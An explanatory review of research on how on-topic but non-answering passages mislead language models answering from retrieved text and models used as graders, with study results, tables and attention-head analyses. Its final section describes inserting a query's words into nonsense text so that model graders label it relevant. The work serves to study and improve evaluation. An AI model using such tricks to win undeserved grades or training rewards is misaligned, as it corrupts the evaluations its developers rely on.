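# How language-model graders are swayed by topically close but misleading content

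## What is a misleading passage, and what does a model grader do?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search tools, often answer questions using text supplied by other software. A distractor is a passage in a model's input that does not help answer the question and may lead the model towards a wrong answer. Language models also work as graders, scoring, comparing or checking text, most of it written by other models. Many papers call such a grader an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Because graders must read text too, a passage that is on topic but useless could in principle distort a grade as well as an answer.

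### On-topic passages without the answer

Many distractors arrive through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, a search component called the retriever picks the handful of passages it ranks highest from a collection of documents. Software adds those passages to the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This lets a model draw on documents that were not in its training data, such as a company's files or yesterday's news, and it reduces invented facts. But it also makes the model dependent on the retriever, which returns its top few passages even when the collection doesn't contain an answer.

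Many retrievers are "dense", meaning that they use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. This closeness tracks topic and wording, which are separate from whether the passage contains the answer. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the two properties semantic relevance and answerability. Its example is a question about which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. A table with the answer gets a similarity score of 0.88. A nearly identical table gets 0.89 because it contains the value "14 days", which is close in meaning to "two weeks" but belongs to the wrong period. On a benchmark of such look-alike tables, the best dense retriever ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of queries,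 but ranked the one table that held the answer first for only 18.2%.

Retrievers have other biases with the same effect. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in only one respect. The retrievers tended to score a document higher if it was short, if the key sentence came first, if it repeated the name in the question, or if its spelling of that name matched the question's exactly. One query was about the publisher of the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. A document that repeats the game's title three times and then reports mixed reviews outranks one that names Ubisoft as the publisher but surrounds that sentence with lines about a town in Nigeria.

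Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* and found that passages also rank higher when they mention something the retriever scores as a likely answer, even if they state the wrong relation. For example, a question about where someone was born could return a passage about the city where that person died.

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) includes a small, clear example. The question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The relevant passage, from an encyclopedia entry on the song, describes how the film's executive producer approached the country singer Willie Nelson about writing it for the soundtrack.

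A passage about the common misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* is a hard negative, a distractor that shares the question's topic and vocabulary but does not contain the answer. A careful reader learns from it only that this film is wrong. But it contains the song's title, the word "film", and the name of a film where the answer would be. When Amiraz and colleagues gave Falcon-3-3B, a small language model, the relevant passage followed by this one, the model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

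An unrelated distractor is a passage chosen without regard to topic, such as one about how glaciers carve valleys. Researchers use such passages as a comparison. If the model does worse with a *Smokey* passage than with a glacier passage of equal length, the likely cause is the *Smokey* passage's resemblance to the question rather than the added text.

Not every hard negative misleads equally. Amiraz and colleagues also tried a passage about other Nelson songs in other films, among them "Always on My Mind" in *The Soldier*, and with that one beside the relevant passage Falcon-3-3B answered correctly. They express the difference as a passage's distracting effect, the probability that a model answers, instead of declining, when given only that irrelevant passage. (A language model wrote both of these distractors to order, so neither is a safe guide to film history.)

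Amiraz and colleagues create four kinds of misleading passage. One kind covers a neighbouring topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln's own. Another describes a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different. The other two contain a wrong answer, either denied outright or given with a warning that it may not be true. To keep the passages irrelevant, they discard any that contains or implies the accepted answer. In research on search engines, "hard negative" has a slightly different sense. It means a passage that the system wrongly ranks as relevant, regardless of its effect on the model that reads it.

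### Grading the same example

People could check how often Falcon-3-3B gets questions like this one right by reading its answers, but there may be thousands, so a second language model is usually used to grade them. The grader's prompt contains the question, the answer under review and instructions about the verdict. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, distinguish three forms of grading by how many answers the grader reads at once.

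| Form | Answers in the prompt | What the grader returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | "Smokey and the Bandit II" | A score, such as 2 out of 10, or a verdict, such as "incorrect" |
| Pairwise | "Smokey and the Bandit II"; "Honeysuckle Rose" | The better of the two |
| Listwise | "Smokey and the Bandit II"; "Honeysuckle Rose"; "The Soldier" | A ranking, or a score for each |

The wording of the instructions varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample pointwise prompt that asks the grader for a step-by-step analysis, then a whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses a simpler prompt with the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect", and a reply counts as "undefined" if the software cannot extract either verdict from it. Pairwise grading is central where developers collect preferences between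 answers, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise grading suits jobs that need an absolute mark, such as feedback to students.

A grader given only a question and an answer has to rely on what it learned about the film in training. A developer can add more information to the prompt.

A reference answer is an answer known to be acceptable, in this case "Honeysuckle Rose". When the grader has the reference, its task is close to comparing two film titles. Laddha and colleagues use a full worked solution as the reference when the dataset has one, and only the final answer otherwise. A reference can also discourage a grader from rewarding wordiness or irrelevant detail, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). References are less suited to tasks such as summarization, where the reference is only one of many acceptable texts.

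The source is the material the answer was supposed to be based on, which for a RAG system is the retrieved passages. An answer can be faithful to the source without matching the reference, and vice versa. If the search had returned only the *Smokey* passage, the reply "the passages do not name the film" would be faithful to the source but would not match the reference. If the model had instead answered "Honeysuckle Rose" from memory, it would match the reference without any support in the source.

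Even a skilled grader cannot detect that a reply contradicts its source if the source is missing from the prompt, unless the grader happens to know the facts from elsewhere. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked a RAG system for the average cost of adding a second storey to a house. The system found three passages on the subject and replied that they gave no way to work out a figure. Kumar and colleagues gave a grader this reply alone three times, and each time it found no error in the fluent, cautious text. When they added the passages, the grader flagged the reply, because one passage contains a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

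A rubric is a written list of criteria for the grader to apply. For the song question, it might award one point for naming exactly one film, three points if that film's soundtrack includes the song, and nothing for background about the singer. This rubric doesn't name the right film, so the grader still has to find out or recall which one it is. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) connects the growing interest in rubrics with the training of models in fields where answers are hard to verify.

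Any of the three forms can include any combination of these additions. In practice, what a grader receives depends largely on who built the check. General-purpose graders receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference, as Kumar and colleagues describe. Tools for checking summaries or RAG answers also receive the source.

### Where misleading content gets in, and the errors it can cause

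The misleading content may be in the graded answer itself. Falcon-3-3B, for example, could have written a paragraph about Willie Nelson, truck driving and life on tour that stayed on topic but never named the right film. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses test answers of this kind. Each of its 15 questions has a checklist of ten elements that a good answer should contain, and each element has a stand-in, which is a sentence that asserts either something adjacent to it or a common misconception on the same sub-topic. When an answer lacks an element, there is a 0.65 probability that the stand-in appears instead. A grader that judges by length or topic coverage cannot tell a stand-in from the element it replaces.

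Misleading content can also appear outside the answer. The *Smokey* passage might be among the retrieved passages given to the grader as the source, or a data error might supply the reference answer for a similar question about a different song. The graded answer is the same in both cases, but the grader now has a wrong film title to compare it with.

In a long output, misleading content can be spread over many pages. Chen and colleagues describe a computational chemistry question about how to simulate an external electric field when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and covered software syntax and related topics at length. Only a few sentences dealt with the orientation, which was the point of the question. Such a report can mislead a grader about whether it answers the user even if every passage in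 it is true.

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing or overrating bad or irrelevant text, such as marking "Smokey and the Bandit II" as correct. A false alarm is flagging correct text as wrong, such as rejecting "Honeysuckle Rose" because the *Smokey* passage lies next to it. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that passes everything never raises a false alarm. Pairwise grading makes the two errors hard to separate, because choosing the worse answer overrates one text and underrates the other.

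Papers call both errors "false positives". Laddha and colleagues use the term for judging an incorrect solution correct, while Kumar and colleagues use it for complaints about text that contains no error. The two papers' false-positive figures are therefore not comparable, because they measure opposite mistakes.

Graders have other weaknesses that can look like susceptibility to hard negatives. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and Xu and colleagues find a version of it among the score options of a rubric. Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, whereas a hard negative can mislead a grader in one line. Deliberate attacks, in which somebody writes text to get an undeserved grade, are a security problem, while hard negatives occur in ordinary use without anyone intending harm.

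These errors matter because developers act on the grades. Model graders serve as raters both in evaluation and in the pipelines that produce training rewards, according to *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), and developers also use them to choose texts for training sets. Suppose a grader tends to accept answers like "Smokey and the Bandit II". On a benchmark, the model's score will be too high. In a data filter, the wrong answer will get through and another model will learn from it. If the grader supplies training rewards, the model being trained will become more likely to give such answers again. False alarms also do harm, because a system that revises its work based on a grader's report may replace a correct answer with a worse one.

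## How far do misleading passages pull models off correct answers?

Researchers know more about how misleading passages affect models' answers than about how they affect models' grades, because an answer is easy to compare with a known correct one. In the experiments below, misleading passages lower accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than twenty percentage points. The experiments use models developed over several years, and their passages also differ considerably.

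### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

Three early studies introduced designs that later work still uses. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the effect sizes they found are weak evidence about current systems.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic word problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and has to work out how many more to buy for three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The added sentence could be on topic (how many kilometres someone rides to the bus station every day) or off topic (someone's shoe size). It could be about Jeanne's neighbour or a stranger called Ada. Its number could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or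 its solution, or far outside that range.

OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. Topic made the largest difference, with the model solving 63.1% of problems when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 68.3% when names in the sentence overlapped with those in the problem, and from 74.6% to 70.2% when its number was in the same range as the problem's. The size of the number hardly mattered (77.2% against 77.8%) when the prompt had the model break each problem into smaller questions first. For a second model, text-davinci-003, overlapping names made no real difference to step-by-step answers.

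Shi and colleagues chose problems that the methods had already solved, so the starting score of 95% is inflated and some of the drop may come from that selection. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences.

The model made two kinds of mistakes. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompt, the model used the 10 to calculate Maria's yearly spending. With another, it did not use the 10 but still answered $96 instead of $48.

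Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, sorted encyclopedia-style passages by how closely they related to the question. They asked each model a question with no passage and recorded its answer. Then they supplied one irrelevant passage and offered three options: the model's earlier answer, a wrong answer that appeared in the passage, and "I'm not sure".

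One question was where the basketball player Julius Erving was born. The accepted answer is New York City, and the wrong option was Baltimore. The unrelated passage described C. J. Bonaparte's homes in Baltimore. The partially related passage combined a paragraph about Erving with a general introduction to Baltimore. For the related passage, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write text that connected Erving to Baltimore, for instance through a memorable game he played there, without saying he was born in the city. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model switched to the wrong option on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

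| Model | Unrelated passage | Partially related | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2 | 85.1 | 83.5 |

All four models did worse with related passages than with unrelated ones, though nearly any passage could mislead Llama2-7B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relatedness, because a language model wrote the related passages while the unrelated ones came from Wikipedia, so style differed too. Listing the wrong answer as an option also raised error rates. In a version with three related passages and one supporting the model's earlier answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered wrongly 5.5% of the time with options and 2.7% when it answered freely. For Llama2-7B, the figures were 42.4% and 14.1%.

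One related passage on its own misled GPT-3.5 Turbo in 22.5% of cases, but in only 1.7% when the prompt also contained supporting text, in this case the model's own earlier account of the answer.

In *Rethinking Relevance*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B-Chat a document that contained the answer, then added distractors, which were documents that a retriever ranked highly but that lacked the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a distractor might describe his wife's horse. Accuracy was 56.42% with the correct document alone, 42.83% with one distractor and 37.81% with eighteen. The first distractor therefore caused almost three quarters of the total drop.

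Cuconasu and colleagues also found that adding random documents can raise accuracy, which surprised many people who build search systems. In a more realistic set-up, where nothing guaranteed that a correct document was present, accuracy was 18.66% with four retrieved documents and 25.30% after fifteen random ones were added. The often-repeated "35%" improvement is this 6.64-point gain expressed relative to the starting accuracy. However, adding one to three random documents to a single retrieved one lowered accuracy from 16.20% to about 13%. The researchers suggest that random text helps the model focus on the correct information, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and it covers only one model on one dataset.

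### Putting a number on a passage

Topic is a crude guide to how much a passage will mislead. The distracting effect, the measure that Amiraz and colleagues proposed, looks at the model's behaviour directly. Their prompt tells the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer, and the score is one minus the probability of that output:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question and p is the passage. The measure takes little compute because the software only reads off a probability, without generating any text.

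Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, these two bands cover 72% of the scores, because the model is usually close to certain one way or the other. Unlike "hard negative", which describes what a passage contains, "hard distractor" describes a passage's effect on a particular model.

Models differ widely on the song question. The passage that links "On the Road Again" to *Smokey and the Bandit II* scores 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.44 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The passage about other Willie Nelson songs is equally on topic but scores 0.34 for Falcon-3-3B and no more than about 0.03 for the six other models.

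Across many passages, the seven models' scores have very high Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, so the models largely agree on which passages are most distracting. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the distracting effect is mostly a property of the passage. This is true of how the passages rank, but not of the size of the effect, as the *Smokey* scores show.

The measure counts any answer as distraction, even a correct one that the model recalled from training. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all the passages for a given question alike, so the scores can still rank those passages. However, the same cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 apply to every question.

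Amiraz and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts errors when the right answer is available. They put a correct passage and a distractor in the same prompt, tried both orders and averaged the results. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly with the correct passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 73.9% with a hard one. Across all seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points, and weak ones by between 0.5 and 5.4.

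Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write four kinds of passage. Those that gave a wrong answer with a warning that it might not be true distracted most, and those that only covered a neighbouring topic distracted least. The researchers also altered a retriever so that it favoured passages close to the question but far from the correct answer, by subtracting the list of numbers representing the answer from the list representing the question. Its results were among the least distracting, while passages from an ordinary retriever were among the most distracting, especially after a second model had re-ranked them.

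This suggests that a passage does most harm when it contains a plausible wrong answer. The passage apparently also has to link that answer to the subject of the question. In the Erving experiment, the unrelated passage contained a wrong city too, but it misled three of the four models fairly rarely.

### Is it the topic or the extra text?

Adding a distractor also makes the prompt longer, which might do harm by itself. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of distractors from that of length, using a benchmark of 270 questions that people wrote about 85 long documents, such as reports, manuals and court filings. Each question appears in five conditions: with its source document alone, with two or four hard negatives added, and with two or four unrelated documents added.

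The comparison depends on the added documents differing only in topic. All of them are 10 to 40 pages long. The unrelated documents for one question are hard negatives for other questions, so both groups come from the same pool and went through the same selection.

Luo and colleagues also checked that the hard negatives did not contain the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer each question from a candidate document's title and abstract, and they discarded the document if the attempt matched the reference answer. A second review rated the remaining candidates for topic, leakage and document type, and software searched them for the answer's words. People then checked the result and flagged 42 of 274 items for repair. These checks could still miss an answer deep inside a long document, particularly a small number, which the word search skips. But such a leak would help the model being tested,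 making hard negatives look less harmful than they are.

Three models then answered the questions from plain-text versions of the documents, and a fourth model graded the answers against the references. The table shows the share of answers that the grader marked correct.

| Model | Source alone | 2 hard negatives | 2 unrelated | 4 hard negatives | 4 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.767 | 0.707 | 0.748 |
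| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.711 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.682 | 0.707 |

For gpt-5-mini, two hard negatives lowered accuracy by 0.030 more than two unrelated documents did (about eight questions out of 270), and four lowered it by 0.041 more than four unrelated documents did (about eleven questions). Pooling both set sizes gives p = 0.016, so if topic made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.6% of experiments.

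The evidence from the other two models is much weaker. With four documents, gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better among hard negatives than among unrelated documents, and grok-4.3 showed the same pattern with two documents. Adding four hard negatives to the source lowered grok-4.3's accuracy significantly (p = 0.026), but it also made the prompt longer, so that comparison can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of length.

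Luo and colleagues call their result directional and caution that they ran each condition only once. They also note that some "unrelated" documents may be on topic by accident, which would shrink the gap, and that prompt lengths match only approximately. With two added documents, the median prompt is about 278,000 characters in the hard-negative condition and 251,000 in the unrelated one.

A rough calculation suggests that this mismatch is too small to explain the result. Going from two to four unrelated documents added about 112,000 characters to the median prompt and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 0.019. At that rate, 27,000 extra characters would lower the score by about 0.005, a sixth of the gap between the two conditions.

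Other doubts about Luo and colleagues' main claim are harder to dismiss. They based it on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions, and choosing a model for that reason makes a chance result more likely. The pooled test also uses every question twice and repeats two of the four hard negatives. The result depends on the scoring method too. Under exact match, which accepts only the reference's own wording, gpt-5-mini shows no penalty for hard negatives at either size, while gemini-3.5-flash shows one at both. Luo and colleagues prefer the grader because exact match rejects many correct answers, but a robust effect would be easier to see by either method.

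The scores also don't show what kind of errors the hard negatives caused. The instructions allowed the model to reply "Not answerable", and the grader marked that reply as wrong. Some of these errors may therefore be needless refusals rather than answers taken from the wrong document.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied the same question with many more distractors. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with short passages, only one of which was the designated source of the answer. They kept the length fixed and varied the share of hard negatives. The rest of the filler was either unrelated Wikipedia passages or repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky.

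The first few hard negatives caused much of the harm. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one dataset, raising their share from zero to 10% caused 58% of the performance loss that came from raising it to 100%. If each hard negative did equal damage, that figure would be 10%. The pattern recurred across most combinations of model, dataset and length. Similarly, in the 2024 result with Llama 2, one distractor caused most of the loss that eighteen did.

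Gao and colleagues then shortened two prompts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, as a filter would. Hard negatives made up 80% of the first mixture and 20% of the second. They removed only hard negatives from the first and only unrelated passages from the second. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens remained, so up to that point the gain came from the shorter prompt. Accuracy diverged only at the end, when hard negatives made up 3% of the distractors in the first prompt and 97% in the second.

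Topic matters most when a prompt goes from having no hard negatives to having a few, which is the comparison MUDDLE makes. Once a long prompt contains plenty of them, removing some helps mainly by making the prompt shorter. The effect of length also depends on the model. Four long unrelated documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by only 0.015. The filtering experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

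### Why better search can bring worse distractors

A better retriever finds more passages that contain the answer, but the wrong passages it returns also resemble the right ones more closely.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, gave three models one correct passage and up to 40 wrong ones. The wrong passages came from e5 (a strong dense retriever), Contriever (a weaker one), BM25 (an older method that matches words) or random sampling. Accuracy generally fell as the number of wrong passages grew, and models did worse when a stronger retriever supplied them. Gemini-1.5-Pro stayed accurate with random passages but not with hard negatives, the wrong passages that a retriever selects as relevant. Many standard tests of long prompts surround the answer with random text, so Jin and colleagues argue that those tests overstate how robust models would be when used with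 a real search engine.

The effect also appeared when the researchers let the retriever choose all the passages. e5 placed a passage with the answer in its top 40 for 90% of the questions, compared with 73% for BM25. But as the number of e5 passages grew, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or dropped sharply, while with BM25 it mostly kept rising or slipped only slightly.

The likely explanation is that a wrong passage reaches the top of the list only if it has the features that the retriever associates with answers, and a language model responds to many of the same features. Amiraz and colleagues found that the average distracting effect of irrelevant passages was greatest near the top of the ranking and smaller further down. Re-ranking with a second model increased the average effect of irrelevant passages in the top five.

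In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured how often search systems return highly distracting passages. They ran four search systems on questions from three datasets and used Qwen 2.5 7B to score how distracting the irrelevant passages were. The table shows the share of questions with at least one hard distractor (a passage scoring above 0.8) in the top ten results.

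| Search system | Questions with a hard distractor in the top ten |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.5% |
| BM25 with re-ranking | 59.6% |
| BGE, a dense retriever | 62.8% |
| BGE with re-ranking | 65.5% |

The share of questions with a hard distractor present varied by dataset. With BGE and re-ranking, it was 76.0% on two datasets but only 44.6% on TriviaQA. The model may still have answered many of these questions correctly. In a separate test with one correct passage among weak distractors, swapping in a single hard distractor lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score by about 6 points on average, in line with the earlier measurements.

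The distractor's position also mattered. One question asked when the United States last hosted the Olympics, with 2002 as the accepted answer. A passage that covered only the Summer Games and mentioned Atlanta in 1996 had a distracting effect of 0.98. The model answered 1996 when that passage came last of five, but 2002 when the researchers moved it to third and left the correct passage where it was.

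In 2025, Cuconasu and colleagues put the best passages from real search results where the model attends most and found no reliable gain over shuffling them. Their explanation is that the top results include both the correct passages and the worst distractors, so a favoured position helps both.

A better search engine is still worth using, even though it retrieves more distractors. With five shuffled passages, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.0% of questions correctly using BGE with re-ranking and 51.0% using plain BM25, because the extra correct passages raised accuracy far more than the extra distractors lowered it.

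### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, small components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so any weight on a misleading passage leaves less for the passage with the answer.

Gao and colleagues turned this into a formula. If p is the share of distractor text that consists of hard negatives, the weight on the correct passage is

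weight(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

where a is the pull that the distractor text would have if all of it were weak filler, b is its pull if all of it were hard negatives, and c comes from the rest of the prompt. When b is larger than a, the weight falls steeply at first and then flattens, which matches the pattern in accuracy. How sharply it bends depends on the ratio b/a. Because the conversion from scores to weights is exponential, a modest difference in raw score produces a large ratio.

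They measured those scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only the 1 to 2% of attention heads most responsible for finding relevant text. The correct passage scored 7 to 10 units above the filler but only 2 to 3 units above the hard negatives. The difference between those margins averaged 5.83, and e to the power 5.83 is about 340. By this estimate, a token in a hard negative draws as much attention as 340 tokens of filler, so if hard negatives make up a tenth of the distractor text, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. The filler was the repeated sentences about grass and sky, and ordinary unrelated prose might draw more attention. The formula also assumes that all tokens of one type have the same score.

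The raw scores are measurements, but the claim that lost attention causes the wrong answers is an inference. Gao and colleagues tested it directly by sharpening the conversion from scores to weights, which should favour the passage with the highest score, but accuracy dropped at every share of hard negatives. They attribute the drop to the model having learned to work with the original setting. That may be right, but the experiment still doesn't support the causal claim. A more selective change looks more promising. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) reports that raising attention to the relevant passage in certain heads could reduce distraction.

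Attention to the wrong passage is only part of the cause. Text in a prompt also makes its own words more likely to appear in the output, an effect that *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls contextual entrainment. It occurs even when the words are unrelated to the question, though false statements in the prompt produce a stronger effect than true ones. Switching off a group of "entrainment heads" weakened the effect considerably and moved the output towards what the model would have produced without the distracting text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence for those heads came from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B.

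Entrainment explains why a wrong word's score rises, but the right word's score can also fall. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that begins "The capital of Germany is". Putting an unrelated sentence about computers and simulations in front of it lowers the raw score of "Berlin" by 2.3, and a false sentence naming Munich as the capital lowers it by 2.6. But "The capital of France is Paris" raises it by 1.8, because it shows the model the pattern to complete. This is only one prompt, but it fits the finding that on-topic text does little harm unless it also offers a rival answer.

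Kukreja and colleagues then looked for the cause of the loss. The information that the model associates with "Germany" stayed essentially intact when they added irrelevant text. But some attention heads, which they named intrusion heads, attended to the irrelevant text while giving less support to the correct answer. The researchers split each head's output by source and found that the part drawn from the irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because the heads passed on less from the question. None of the twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores was an entrainment head.

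Measuring a head's contribution this way shows a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added context at the position where the model produces its answer. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also help the model use good evidence, recovered only 30.5%. In a diagnostic test, they replaced the model's internal state at the answer position with the state from a run without distractors, which recovered 97.6%. This method isn't a usable remedy because it requires a clean copy of the prompt, but it locates most of the damage at one point in the computation.

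Kukreja and colleagues identified the intrusion heads using unrelated text, but two of the four tasks had distractors closer to the subject. Blocking the heads recovered 63.3% of the loss on medical questions surrounded by other research abstracts, and 48.5% on questions surrounded by extra Wikipedia paragraphs. The same heads therefore seem to play a part when the distractor is on topic. It is still unclear why on-topic text does more damage than unrelated text. The extra attention that Gao and colleagues measured is a plausible cause. A good test would be to equalize the attention that the two kinds of text receive and see whether the difference in accuracy disappears.

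## Do graders mistake shared words for relevance?

Graders also encounter hard negatives, and relevance grading is the simplest task that shows their effect. The grader is given a search query and one passage, and rates how well the passage answers the query. It doesn't have to compare two answers or check any facts.

Search researchers need many such labels to build test collections, which they use to compare search systems. A test collection consists of documents, queries, and labels recording which documents answer which query. Many well-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes. NIST's assessors read and label the passages themselves, often on a four-point scale. The last column of the table gives made-up examples for "do goldfish grow", a real query from the 2019 collection.

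| Label | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | Devoted to the query, with the exact answer | Adult lengths of common goldfish varieties |
| 2 | Highly relevant | Has some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | A long pond-care guide that mentions a goldfish outgrowing its tank |
| 1 | Related | On the topic, but without an answer | What to feed goldfish |
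| 0 | Irrelevant | Nothing to do with the query | The price of concrete floors |

When researchers need a yes-or-no label, TREC's convention is to count 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as non-relevant. The definition of label 1 is close to that of a hard negative, so giving a hard negative a 1 is correct, and only a 2 or 3 is a false acceptance.

Benescu and de Jong (2026) give an example in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 2 for the goldfish query to a passage about dolphin fish, which can grow more than an inch a week. Its explanation was that the passage has clear information about how fast dolphin fish grow.

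### More "relevant" labels than people give

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They had nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, all now several generations old, label 4,222 passages for relevance to 129 queries from the 2021 and 2022 TREC collections. Every passage had ranked in the top ten of at least one of seven search systems, so even the irrelevant ones tended to resemble the query. Labelling them all cost $2.63 with LLaMA3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4, which helps explain the appeal of model graders.

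NIST's assessors marked 33% of these passages as relevant. The table shows the results for five of the larger models with the simplest of three prompts.

| Model | Marked relevant | Correct when it marked "relevant" | Correct when it marked "non-relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
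| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% |

For every model, a "non-relevant" label was more trustworthy than a "relevant" one. The labels also depended on the prompt. Asking GPT-4 to explain its label cut its share of "relevant" labels from 53% to 31%, while a prompt about how useful the passage would be for a report raised it to 57%.

When Alaofi and colleagues read through the disagreements, they noticed that falsely accepted passages often contained the query's words, so they measured the overlap. Passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for passages it correctly accepted and 71% for passages it correctly rejected. The order was the same for all nine models.

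This is only a correlation. A passage that repeats the query's words is usually also close to its topic, and the topic might have misled the grader instead. To separate the two effects, the researchers added query words to text that should have been graded irrelevant.

### Adding the query to text that doesn't answer it

The researchers used two kinds of text. One was nonsense made of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English. The other was real passages that both NIST and the model under test had labelled non-relevant, with 50 passages for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted either the whole query at a random point in each text or the query's words separately, scattered through it. Neither change adds an answer to the query, so they counted any label above 0 as an error.

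With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the nonsense passages "perfectly relevant" when they contained the whole query. Scattering the query's words through the passage misled it less often. With real passages, GPT-4 got more labels wrong, but the errors were smaller, and most of the wrong labels were a 1.

Some of those 1s are defensible, because a 1 on the scale is for passages that "seem related" to the query, and a passage that contains the query does. But a 3 for random words isn't justified under any reading of the scale.

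Most of the nine models made errors in these tests. GPT-4o made the fewest, particularly on nonsense text. Every model generally made more errors on real passages than on nonsense. Lengthening the nonsense to 200 or 400 words had no consistent effect, except that GPT-4 made more errors as the length grew.

### How good agreement hides the problem

Researchers usually validate a grader by measuring its overall agreement with people. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. By this measure, most of the capable models in the 2024 study agreed with NIST about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier research.

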